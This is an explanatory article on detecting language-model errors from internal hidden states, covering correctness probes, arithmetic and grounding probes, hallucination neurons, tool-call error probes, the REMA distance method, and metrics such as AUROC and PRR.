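# Detecting Language-Model Failures from Internal Representations Without Error-Specific Probes

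## What does it mean to detect a failure without naming the kind of error?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing which word or piece of a word should come next. In doing so, it produces large arrays of numbers, called internal representations, which contain some information about whether the text is right. Error detection from internal representations uses this information to warn of possible errors. Most detectors target one class of error, such as false facts or wrong sums. A general detector is meant to flag any failure, and its builders give it no labels for the kind of error.

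Suppose a hospital uses one model to draft summaries of clinical trials. In one draft, the model cites a journal article that does not exist. In another, it adds 128 patients to 94 and gets 212. In a third, it notes that every patient who recovered had taken the drug, and concludes that every patient who took the drug recovered. The hospital could build separate detectors for invented sources, bad arithmetic and bad logic, but each would need its own collection of labelled mistakes. It would rather have a single detector that catches all of them, and preferably also kinds of mistake nobody has seen yet.

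### From hidden states to a probe

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) lists Llama-3.1-8B, an open model common in this research, as having 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. An answer of 200 tokens therefore produces 6,400 hidden states, or about 26 million numbers.

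That is far too much for a small classifier. The usual practice is to pick one layer and then pool, which means reducing the hidden states of many tokens to one vector. Last-token pooling keeps the final token's hidden state and drops the rest. Mean pooling averages over all *T* tokens:

$$a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

A probe is a small classifier that takes this vector and outputs a probability. The standard choice is logistic regression:

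$$p = \sigma\left(w \cdot \frac{a-\mu}{s} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the training examples. Standardizing with them stops a coordinate from dominating just because its numbers are large. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the offset *b*, while the language model stays frozen. The function *σ* maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, so that a sum of 0 becomes 0.5 and a sum of 3 becomes 0.95. Goel and colleagues chose a linear probe because it succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two groups of hidden states, whereas a more flexible classifier could score well by learning a complicated boundary.

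*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of a probe's output. In a reasoning trace (the step-by-step text before the final answer), the model Qwen2.5-3B used 30 where it needed 7, the number of days in a week. It rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, the same rating it gave on a problem it solved correctly. The probe scored the wrong trace 0.932 and the correct one 0.004. These two traces were picked for illustration, so they don't show how often the probe is right.

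The formula is the same whatever the probe detects. The labels make the difference.

### Three levels of supervision

"Without error-specific probes" can mean three things, which differ in how much somebody must already know about right and wrong.

The most supervised design is the correctness probe, which is trained on right and wrong outputs with all errors in one class. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ask a model questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, and train a linear probe on the hidden states. A wrong date and a wrong sum get the same label. Nobody has to identify the kind of error, but the method still needs a reference answer for every training question and a reliable grader. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the stored labels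 mark as incorrect some correct answers and the answers that the grader could not parse. A probe trained on such labels may partly learn to recognise odd formatting. Putting all errors in one class also doesn't balance them. If nine in ten training failures are arithmetic errors, the result is close to a probe for arithmetic errors.

A one-class detector needs no examples of failure. Its builders fit it to cases that are correct, or that they trust for some other reason, and it scores a new case by how far the model's hidden states lie from those in the fitted cases. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) wrote in *REMA* that there was still no general framework for diverse reasoning failures. Their method measures the distance to the nearest correct examples. This approach is appealing because correct reasoning on a given task may vary less than errors do. But someone must first establish which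 examples are correct. *REMA* does this by exact match with the reference answer, ignoring only letter case and surrounding spaces, so an answer of "seven" would count as an error if the reference answer is "7".

A label-free score is a fixed formula applied to hidden states, such as the distance a token's hidden state travels between the first layer and the last. Computing the score requires no correctness labels, but using it to detect failures tends to require them. Researchers have to decide whether a long or short distance suggests a failure, which layers to use, and what threshold to set, and they can check those decisions only on outputs whose correctness is known. A researcher who uses labelled test results to pick the best of 32 layers has used supervision, even if the score is called label-free.

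At any of these levels, the builder must also decide what counts as a failure, because a wrong step does not always lead to a wrong answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of the structure of reasoning traces, found that errors in single steps seldom affected the final answer in the models it examined. Where a wrong step went unused, the model had often switched to another strategy (40% of cases) or checked and corrected the step (33.3%). A detector that flags every wrong step will therefore flag many responses whose final answer is correct.

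### How to score a detector

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5. If a detector ranks four outputs, from most to least suspicious, as wrong, right, wrong, right, the wrong output ranks higher in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Orgad and colleagues probed Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions and got an AUROC of 0.71 from the last token of the response. When they moved the probe to the tokens that hold the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, they got 0.85.

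An AUROC belongs to one target, and it can be excellent for one and useless for its neighbour. Goel and colleagues planted wrong values in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes to spot the corrupted context. Those probes scored above 0.98 in all five model variants. The same probe scores, used to predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer, came out between 0.47 and 0.53. (Nobody had trained the probes for that second job, so the result does not prove that the hidden states lack the information.)

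The overall AUROC for a mixture of failures is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. If 80% of failures are arithmetic slips, on which a detector has an AUROC of 0.95, and 20% are invented citations, on which it performs at chance, its overall AUROC is still 0.86. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also notes that an aggregate score can hide which errors are missed by detectors that sample a model several times and compare the answers.

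PRR, the prediction-rejection ratio, starts from a different use. An operator throws out outputs from the most suspicious down and tracks the average correctness of what remains. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, define it from the area under that curve:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{detector}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

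A PRR of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. For the four outputs above, the share of kept answers that are right is 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1 when the operator rejects none, one, two and three. These average 0.67, compared with 0.79 for a perfect ranking and 0.50 for random rejection, so the PRR is about 0.57. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when an output can be partly correct, such as a mostly accurate summary.

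Sequence probability, or MSP, is an easily computed alternative to any detector built on hidden states. It is the probability that the model assigned to its own output. If the model gave the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the sequence probability is their product, 0.36. A low value is a warning that the answer may be wrong. Computing the score requires neither labels nor hidden states.

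Transfer is performance on a dataset or task that played no part in building the detector. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, probes trained on maths problems scored an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a test of commonsense reasoning, where probes trained on ARC-Challenge itself scored 0.63 to 0.69. Most of the margin over chance was gone. How far the new task lies from the old one matters a good deal, so Stacey and colleagues test each probe in five settings:

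- after training on the test dataset's own training data;
- after training on a range of datasets with the test dataset left out;
- after training on one other dataset of the same task;
- after training on several datasets of a different task;
- after training on one dataset of a different task.

Some design choices matter mainly when a detector is used on a task it wasn't trained on. For example, mean pooling over the response and last-token pooling had nearly equal PRR on familiar data (0.58 and 0.57), but after training on several datasets of a different task, mean pooling scored 0.25 and last-token pooling 0.09.

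How often an alarm will be right depends on how common failures are, so an operator can't learn it from these measures alone. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, and a detector catches 60% of the errors and falsely flags 15% of the correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, it flags 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 135 of the 900 correct ones. About 31% of its 195 alarms are right, roughly three times the 10% expected from picking outputs at random, and it misses 40 errors. The same detector's alarms would be right 80% of the time if half of all outputs were wrong, and about 4% of the time if 1% were wrong. Its AUROC would be the same in every case, provided the errors were of the same sort.

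### The case for a general detector

Lists of error types miss some errors. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, collected 601 wrong solutions to school maths problems from a one-billion-parameter model. They read thirty, defined six types of error from them, and sorted the rest. The types covered 93.51% of the solutions, leaving about 39 that fit none. That list was made for one small model on one narrow kind of problem, so a list drawn up in advance for a general-purpose assistant would presumably miss more. Even "hallucination" has no settled meaning. Orgad and colleagues cite a count of 31 competing frameworks for it, and argue that general-purpose models need detection that can address any error type.

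Labels for each class are also expensive. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted the mistakes in long reasoning traces into 23 types. They recruited annotators with master's degrees and doctorates, and say the high cost limited the size of their dataset to 1,236 traces. The mix of errors also varies by model. Calculation errors made up 17.9% of the mistakes of QwQ-32B-Preview but 3.1% of those of DeepSeek-R1, so a collection gathered from one model may hold few examples of what another gets wrong. *ReasoningLens* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing traces, used GPT-5.4 to write errors into clean traces because natural errors were too unevenly spread across types. This fills the gaps, but the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) cautions that detectors trained on synthetic errors may not generalise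 to unseen types.

An output can also contain more than one kind of error. A model can misread a question and also get the arithmetic wrong, and Misra and colleagues let one solution fall under several types. Separate probes could in principle handle such cases, but their false alarms add up. If each probe wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, independently of the others, three probes together flag 14% of them, and 23 probes flag 69%.

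Some direct evidence indicates that different kinds of errors can share a signal. Goel and colleagues trained probes on four types of planted error and tested them on a fifth, and AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and held-out type. However, all five types were synthetic arithmetic errors in text given to the model, which are very different from an invented citation.

### The case against expecting one

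Different errors may come from different computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced internal mechanisms in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the paper found a circuit related to hallucination in which "known entity" features (internal units that respond to familiar names) suppress a default response. For addition, a review of the paper describes features that act like entries in a lookup table, one of which responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes a result ending in 5. If an invented citation comes from a fault in the name-recognition circuit and a wrong total from a fault in the table, there is no particular reason to expect the two to look alike in the hidden states. Orgad and colleagues reached a similar view from their probes and call the signals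 of truthfulness "skill-specific".

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, divide hallucinations by where inference goes wrong. The model may lack the fact, have learned a falsehood, waver between lines of reasoning, or have the fact but be distracted from it. In one example of distraction, a model was told that a musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records but never belonged to the All-Stars. It picked Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, although Clapton did play with the All-Stars, apparently because the record label influenced it more than the explicit exclusion. Their detector removes influential keywords from the prompt and measures how the model's preference shifts. It reached an AUROC of 0.949 on trivia questions, against 0.873 for the best detector built on internal representations, but did worse on school maths, with 0.747 against 0.806. No family of detectors was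 best on every benchmark. Differences in the type of hallucination plausibly explain these results, but this is not proven, since Tong and colleagues assigned the types after the fact and by different rules for each benchmark.

Errors with different causes, such as a wrong sum and an invented source, could still leave the later layers in a similar state of uncertainty. A falsehood that the model learned in training and repeats consistently is harder to detect, because the computation may be the same as for a true fact. Tong and colleagues put 47.6% of the trivia errors in this class and recommend checking them against outside evidence. But their figures suggest that at least some of these errors do leave a trace in the representations, assuming the shares hold for the same test set. A detector that was at chance on these errors and perfect on all the others could not have an AUROC above 0.76,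 and the representation-based detector scored 0.873.

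## How do probes built for one kind of error work, and how far do they reach?

Error probes grew out of probes for truth. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) presented evidence that a model's internal state reveals whether a statement is true, including statements the model itself writes. Its detector is called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations). Later probes mostly follow the same basic method but differ in their labels and in which tokens they read.

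### The early truth probes, 2023 and 2024

Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. They collected statements on six topics and fed them to the model one at a time. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which rebuilt the classifier, describes its input as the hidden state of the statement's final token. The classifier is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which gives it about 1.1 million weights when the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe would have 4,096 weights. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so a classifier that had only learned the vocabulary of its training topics would do badly.

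The training statements covered various topics, but as *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts, they were all affirmative, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that the classifier fails on negated statements. For example, it might classify "The Danube flows through Vienna" correctly but misclassify "The Danube does not flow through Vienna". One possible explanation is that the classifier had learned whether the words of a statement belong together, which tracks truth only when the statement isn't negated.

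Orgad and colleagues tested probes on models' own answers rather than on prepared statements. They used four models of seven or eight billion parameters and ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film roles and the sentiment of reviews, and did not restrict the length of the answers. Like the trivia probes described earlier, probes on other tasks did best at the tokens that hold the answer. Orgad and colleagues defined these as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the response is correct, and used a language model to find them. The AUROCs below are for Mistral-7b-instruct. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model reads pronouns. The first row uses no probe, only the lowest logit among the answer tokens. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

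| Signal | Trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer-token logit | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe applied at the end of the question, before the model has answered, can only pick up how likely the model is to get the question right. That signal alone gives scores of 0.72 to 0.82.

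Each of these probes was trained to predict correctness, but on only one dataset, and most transferred poorly to others. Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer because they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for signals that reverse between tasks, so no score could fall below 0.5. They also used the token and layer that worked best on the target dataset. Even with these advantages, the transferred probes rarely beat the lowest answer-token logit, which requires no training. The exceptions were datasets that call on similar skills. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions and among three tests of common-sense reasoning.

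The hidden states also hold some information about the kind of error. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern. Across the four models, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. This suggests that the hidden states mark a repeated wrong answer less clearly than widely varying answers. However, these figures measure how well a probe separates one pattern from the rest, so a low AUROC doesn't mean that the errors go undetected.

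### Arithmetic errors

Arithmetic errors are the easiest to label because a sum has a single right answer that a program can compute. In early work on a related kind of problem, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on synthetic school maths and could sometimes predict a mistake from a model's internal states before it began its answer. They had deliberately kept the sums easy, so the mistakes presumably came more from choosing what to compute than from calculating it.

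Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, additions such as "327+471=" and read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so they focused on the first digit of the result, where most of its errors occurred. They used 800 sums, half of which the model had answered wrongly, and trained their probes on 70% of the sums.

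An ordinary linear regression could not recover the digit. The deeper layers arrange digits in a circle, like the hours on a clock, so Sun and colleagues built a probe of that shape. It projects the hidden state *x* onto a plane, using two learned vectors, and converts the angle into a digit:

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

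An angle of 252 degrees, for example, gives 7. They trained one such probe to predict the digit the model was about to write, and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum. Each was right more than 90% of the time in the last layers, even though the model got half the sums wrong. The error detector flags an error when the two predictions differ, such as when the first probe predicts 6 and the second predicts 7. Most of the detectors they tried, including simpler ones trained directly to classify answers as right or wrong, were over 90% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

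Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably sharpen a partial, noisy version of the right answer that the model fails to use. To check whether the second probe just does the addition itself, they looked at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If having the inputs were enough, a probe at that layer should also have produced the sum, but the correct result became readable only much deeper in the model.

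The detectors also worked inside word problems. Sun and colleagues took the addition-only problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and had the model write each step as an equation, which gave 685 steps. Detectors trained on such steps were 80% to 90% accurate. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on them, which suggests that the model represents a sum similarly in both settings.

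The detectors were less useful for correcting wrong steps than for finding them. One detector flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. Sun and colleagues then told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and had it try again. With the best wording, this corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and spoiled none of the 22 correct ones. The method has mainly been shown to work on addition, with some supporting results on subtraction, and in reasoning that follows a fixed format. A detector of this kind also can't catch the mistake when a model adds the wrong two numbers correctly.

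### Answers their sources do not support

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The characteristic failure is an ungrounded answer, one that contains something the documents don't support. RAGTruth is a collection of such answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on 15,090 of its responses.

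Rathmayr and colleagues' probe uses the hidden states of a second model, the observer, rather than those of the model that wrote the answer. The observer reads the documents, the question and the finished response, and generates no text. The probe is a logistic regression on the observer's hidden states at a middle layer, averaged over the response and reduced to the 512 directions along which the training data vary most. Without this reduction or a similar constraint, the probe on their largest observer ranked its training examples almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.9995) but scored only 0.801 on new ones. With the reduction, the test score rose to 0.894.

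Averaging across tokens also helped, scoring at least 0.07 higher than reading only the second-to-last token at every layer compared. Unlike an arithmetic error, which occurs at a known position, an unsupported claim can appear anywhere in a response, so reading a single position is unreliable.

On RAGTruth's test set, the probes scored between 0.879 and 0.894 across four observers. Asking the same observers whether any part of the response was unsupported gave scores of 0.418 to 0.728, although Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one wording of the question. They also list a published AUROC of 0.803 for SAPLMA on this benchmark, but that figure comes only from the outputs of Llama models, so it isn't directly comparable to the probes' scores.

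Rathmayr and colleagues then tested the probes, with no further training, on HaluEval, another collection of hallucinated text. The AUROC on question answering was 0.837 to 0.943, higher than on RAGTruth for three of the four observers. It was 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summarisation. The dialogue scores may be lower because RAGTruth has no dialogues. The summarisation scores need another explanation, since a third of RAGTruth's test set consists of summaries, and the probes scored 0.770 to 0.838 on those. The summarisation tasks in the two datasets may pose different problems to a probe. The probes may also have learned something about how RAGTruth's annotators decide what counts as a hallucination, a possibility that Rathmayr and colleagues leave open.

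### Hallucination neurons

Some detectors look at individual neurons, the units inside each layer whose outputs get added to the hidden state. Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons predict whether it will hallucinate. They identified these "H-neurons" using trivia questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, asked whether the same neurons predict hallucination in other fields.

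Vaddi and Vaddi took five models of three to eight billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and vulnerabilities in computer code. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of the weight vector through which it affects the hidden state, so a highly active neuron with little influence gets a low score. This gives about 322,000 scores per question in the smallest model. For each domain, they fitted a logistic regression to the scores with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and called the neurons with nonzero weights the H-neurons for that domain. They counted any answer that doesn't match the reference as a "hallucination", so the probes are correctness detectors, each trained on one domain.

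The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains, with a clear drop in all five models. Some scored well below chance in a new domain. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, which means it usually rated the model's correct answers as more suspect than its wrong ones. But the code classifiers averaged only 0.585 on code itself, so their failures in other domains are not very informative.

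Vaddi and Vaddi offer three explanations. Models may store knowledge of different fields in different neurons, so that a hallucination is a failure to retrieve knowledge from one field's store. Models may instead use different reasoning circuits for each field, which fail separately. Or the classifiers may be detecting the model's confidence, and a model can be overconfident in one field and not in another. Vaddi and Vaddi lean towards the first two, partly because they think scores below chance suggest conflicting pathways rather than just a lack of shared signal. They also note that transfer was better between law and science (0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other), and suggest that both fields need structured logical inference.

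The law and science datasets are the only two multiple-choice exams among the six, so their shared format may have helped the classifiers transfer between them as much as shared logic did. Format could also produce scores below chance. If a model errs mostly when it answers "yes" on one task and mostly when it answers "no" on another, a classifier that learns from the first task to treat "yes" as a sign of error will get the second task backwards.

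Two further results make it hard to infer much about mechanisms from which neurons a classifier selects. When Vaddi and Vaddi refitted a classifier on the same domain with different random seeds, on average only 47% of the neurons selected by either of two fits were selected by both. Switching the H-neurons off changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the causes are spread across many redundant neurons. If so, the selected neurons are a symptom of the failure, and their differing between domains doesn't show that the causes differ. The fall in detection accuracy doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

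### Wrong tool calls

Models increasingly act by calling tools, such as a calendar or a payment system. They can pick the wrong tool, invent a parameter, or pass a plausible but incorrect value. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting such errors with up to 86.4% accuracy from hidden states that the model already computes while generating the call.

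Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, extended this to 18 models, with 750 test calls for each. They trained linear probes on the last token of the call and pooled six types of error into one class. For most of the models reliable enough to include, AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers, and it was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for models with around eight billion. But to catch 90% of errors, the probes on the 70-billion-parameter models still wrongly flagged an average of 34% of correct calls. At that rate, catching 71 of the 79 errors that Llama-3.3-70B made in its 750 calls would produce about 228 false alarms.

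Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on three types of error and tested them on the other three. For many models, the AUROC stayed above 0.75. This is the most direct evidence here that a narrow probe can detect kinds of error it wasn't trained on. Yeats and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have a general representation of an incorrect call.

The mix of errors calls for some caution about the transfer results. For Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two groups of error types contains only 28 errors, 20 of them arguments of the wrong data type, so the test covers less variety than three new types would suggest. The probe might also be detecting the programming language rather than the error. Java and JavaScript calls make up a fifth of the benchmark but 54 of this model's 79 errors, and a detector that recognised only those two languages would score about 0.77 on the model's errors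 as a whole. Such a probe could appear to generalise to new error types because it would flag calls in the same two languages. Results within a single language would show how much transfer remains without this shortcut.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes to detect tool errors using only ordinary tool use. They then tested the probes for the same kind of error on held-out tasks, some ordinary and some that included an attack on the model. The probes read the last token before the tool call, so they had to predict an error the model had not yet made. The last column gives the AUROC of token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

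| Model | Probe, ordinary use | Probe, prompt injection | Probe, tool poisoning | Probe, system override | Entropy, system override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.575 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.431 | 0.758 |

Two of the three attacks barely affected the probes. The third, system override, lowered every probe's performance and pushed one below chance. Entropy had a higher AUROC than the probes in every condition for every model, including ordinary use, but after correction for the number of comparisons, only the gap for Qwen2.5-14B under system override was statistically significant. The probes were mediocre even without an attack, so the attacks explain only part of their poor performance.

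### What specialisation buys, and when a narrow probe reaches further

The clearest evidence that specialisation improves accuracy comes from a side experiment by Rathmayr and colleagues. Their specialised probes, trained on about 15,000 examples of ungrounded answers, reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth. A second set, trained on 6.6 to 28 times as many examples to predict whether answers to general questions were correct, reached 0.642 to 0.723. Other settings also differed between the two sets, but the specialised probes still led by 0.080 to 0.208 after the researchers removed the largest of those differences.

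An operator can also use a specialised probe's alarm to decide what to do next, whereas a general detector's alarm indicates only that something may be wrong. For example, the system can send a sum to a calculator when an arithmetic probe fires, and a person can compare the response with the source when a grounding probe fires.

Some kinds of error take far more work to label than others. Labelling sums takes almost none, while for RAGTruth people had to read thousands of responses and mark the unsupported parts. A probe built for one kind of error also doesn't detect other kinds. For example, a grounding probe should pass a faithful summary of a false document, because its training labels don't distinguish that from a faithful summary of a true one.

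Narrow probes have transferred best when the model was doing the same thing in a new setting, such as adding numbers inside a word problem instead of a bare sum, or answering a different set of trivia questions. Grounding probes also worked on responses from models left out of their training data. RAGTruth's responses come from six models, and leaving one out of training changed the AUROC on its responses by about 0.02 at most. A shared task name is a much poorer guide to whether a probe will transfer, as the two kinds of summarisation show. The hospital from the previous section could reasonably try a probe trained on bare sums to check patient totals, at least where its model writes them out as equations. It should not expect the same probe to detect an invented journal article, and it would need labelled examples from its own trial summaries to find out whether a grounding probe trained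 on RAGTruth works on them.

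## Can failure be measured as distance from correct reasoning?

If distance from correct outputs were a reliable sign of failure, the hospital could build a one-class detector from sound trial summaries alone.

Li and colleagues applied this idea to reasoning in September 2025. Their method, REMA, is based on the hypothesis that the hidden states of a model's correct answers to a task lie on or near a "reasoning manifold", and that those of all kinds of failures lie further away. A manifold is a shape with fewer dimensions than the space that contains it, such as the two-dimensional surface of the Earth in three-dimensional space. They estimated that the hidden states of correct and wrong answers both occupy far fewer dimensions than the thousands available, so the hypothesis depends on the distance between the two groups.

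### How REMA measures distance

Li and colleagues run a model on a dataset and label each output correct or incorrect by exact match. They mean-pool the hidden states at each layer, which gives each output one vector per layer. The vectors of the correct outputs form the reference set.

The deviation of a wrong output *j* at layer *l* is its average distance to the *k* nearest correct outputs, which form the set *N*:

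$$D_j^l = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N} \lVert z_j^l - z_i^l \rVert$$

Here *z* is an output's averaged vector, and Li and colleagues set *k* to 5. They compute the same quantity for each correct output, using its five nearest neighbours among the other correct outputs. The mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of these distances describe how far apart correct outputs normally lie at that layer. The divergence point of a wrong output is the first layer where

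$$D_j^l > \mu^l + 2\sigma^l$$

Suppose *μ* is 1.0 and *σ* is 0.2 at three successive layers, which makes the threshold 1.4. At the first of these layers, the five correct outputs nearest to a wrong output are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 away from it, so its deviation is 1.1. The deviation rises to 1.3 at the second layer and 1.5 at the third. The third layer is therefore the divergence point, which Li and colleagues would interpret as the place where the reasoning began to go off track. In a real model, *μ* and *σ* differ from layer to layer.

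Li and colleagues designed REMA to diagnose outputs already known to be wrong. An operator could turn it into a detector by computing the same distance for a new output and flagging large values. This would require no labelled errors, but it would work only if enough wrong outputs had distances large enough to distinguish them from correct ones.

### From a significant gap to a detection rate

Li and colleagues ran their main tests on five models of 3 to 11 billion parameters, using seven datasets. Three datasets are text only: GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other four contain questions about images: VQAv2 (everyday pictures), SNLI-VE (whether a picture supports or contradicts a statement), AI2D (school science diagrams) and MathVista (maths with figures). Two of the models accept only text and were tested only on the first three datasets,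 so there were 27 pairs of model and dataset.

In all 27, the wrong outputs lay further from the correct ones, on average, than the correct ones lay from each other. The relative deviation (the ratio of the two averages, minus one) ranged from 0.21 to 0.73. Li and colleagues also tested three larger models, the biggest with 90 billion parameters, on one task each and found the same pattern.

Wrong outputs were also further away than correct ones with all four methods of pooling the tokens, on all three pairs of model and task. The t-statistic, which measures how clearly two averages differ, was higher for mean pooling than for last-token pooling in all three comparisons (58.9 against 48.8, 18.3 against 13.2, and 10.8 against 8.3). An average weighted by the model's attention did about as well as mean pooling.

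A large t-statistic doesn't mean that a detector works well. It divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference, and the uncertainty shrinks as the samples grow. With enough outputs, even two heavily overlapping groups give a large value. Li and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the distance, but the t-statistics and sample sizes allow a rough estimate. If both groups of distances follow bell curves of equal width, then

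$$d \approx t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{wrong}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where *d* is the gap measured in standard deviations and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-VL on AI2D, about 818 wrong and 2,270 right answers with a t-statistic of 21.17 give a *d* of 0.86 and an AUROC of about 0.73. The last column below gives this estimate for six of the pairs.

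| Model and task | Accuracy | Relative deviation | t-statistic | Rough AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B), MATH | 11.4% | 0.21 | 5.4 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 (4B), GPQA | 26.4% | 0.27 | 10.8 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B), SNLI-VE | 97.8% | 0.49 | 18.3 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B), AI2D | 73.5% | 0.28 | 21.2 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 (4B), GSM8K | 22.3% | 0.33 | 24.8 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B), SNLI-VE | 76.6% | 0.59 | 58.9 | 0.99 |

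Qwen2.5-VL has a higher t-statistic on AI2D than on SNLI-VE but a far lower estimated AUROC. The estimates range from 0.70 to 0.99 across all 27 pairs, and from 0.70 to 0.90 across the text tasks alone. They are crude because real distances may not follow normal distributions and the published t-statistics are averages over layers. If the estimates are accurate, distance would be a respectable detector on most of these tasks.

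### A correct answer may have counted as its own neighbour

There is reason to doubt that they would hold up, at least on text. Li and colleagues state that they excluded each correct output from its own neighbours, but their published distances look as if they had not.

In an appendix, they give the average distances for Qwen3 on GPQA with 5, 10, 15 and 20 neighbours. The headings for right and wrong outputs appear to be swapped, because the averages over layers match those in the main results only the other way round. (In the discussion of a second table with the same problem, Li and colleagues take the reversal as real and suggest that correct reasoning on GPQA spreads out more than wrong reasoning.) With the headings corrected, subtraction gives the average distance to each successive group of five neighbours. At the last layer, the results are:

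| Neighbours, from nearest to furthest | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 176.9 | 139.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 194.4 | 193.6 |
| 11 to 15 | 206.3 | 205.7 |
| 16 to 20 | 213.7 | 213.5 |

The whole gap between correct and wrong outputs lies in the first five neighbours. Beyond those, a wrong output is almost exactly as far from the correct ones as a correct output is. This pattern would appear if each correct output were counted as its own neighbour, at a distance of zero. In that case, the other four of its first five neighbours were 174.5 away on average, close to the 176.9 for wrong outputs. A near-duplicate of every correct output could have the same effect, but that is unlikely in a set of separately written science questions.

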